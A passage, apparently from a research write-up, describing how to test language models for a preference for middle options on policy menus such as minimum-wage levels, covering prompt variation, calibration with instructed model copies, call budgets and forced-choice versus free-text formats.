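Beauchamp and colleagues corrected for people's preference for the middle option when choosing between amounts of money, but nobody appears to have tried the same correction on a language model's policy choices. The version above also assumes that the penalty is the same at both ends of the menu and that the options give the model no information about what the asker wants. The menus with fixed ends partly test the second assumption.

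### Running the test

Thousands of runs on a single prompt would make the result look more certain than it is. In the language study, 88% of the variation in the models' neutral writing came from differences between prompts given to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Language accounted for 62% of the remaining variation, and the choice of model for 12%. The study measured writing rather than choices, but its results are still a strong reason to use several wordings, many issues and more than one language, and to treat each issue as one piece of evidence.

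Testing 100 issues this way is feasible. It takes 70,000 calls to the model, less than half the number of interviews that Rupprecht and colleagues ran for their survey experiment. The two-option menu can be printed in two orders and each of the two three-option menus in six, which makes 14 orderings. With five wordings and ten runs of each combination, one issue takes 700 calls.

The tester should also try the test on models whose habits are known, much as Wightman and colleagues did with their imaginary midpoint model. The tester can instruct one copy of a model to always take the middle option, another to favour $17, and a third to choose the wage closest to half of a $28 median. If the results don't differ between these copies, the tester can't trust the results for a model without such instructions.

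Researchers should present every menu in two formats, forced choice and free text. In free text, the model responds to the menu as it would to a user, and a judge who hasn't seen the menu records which wage the model recommends, if any. Researchers should also report how many responses make no recommendation. If a model recommends a wage in only a fifth of its free-text responses, those may be the cases where its preference is strongest, so comparing them with its forced choices could be misleading.

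A model may switch from $12 to $17 when forced to choose, but set out the arguments without recommending either when it can write freely. People who ask it about the minimum wage in conversation would then rarely see its preference for the middle. The preference would appear every time in software that requires the model to return a single option, and in any political questionnaire that offers a ranked list of policies.
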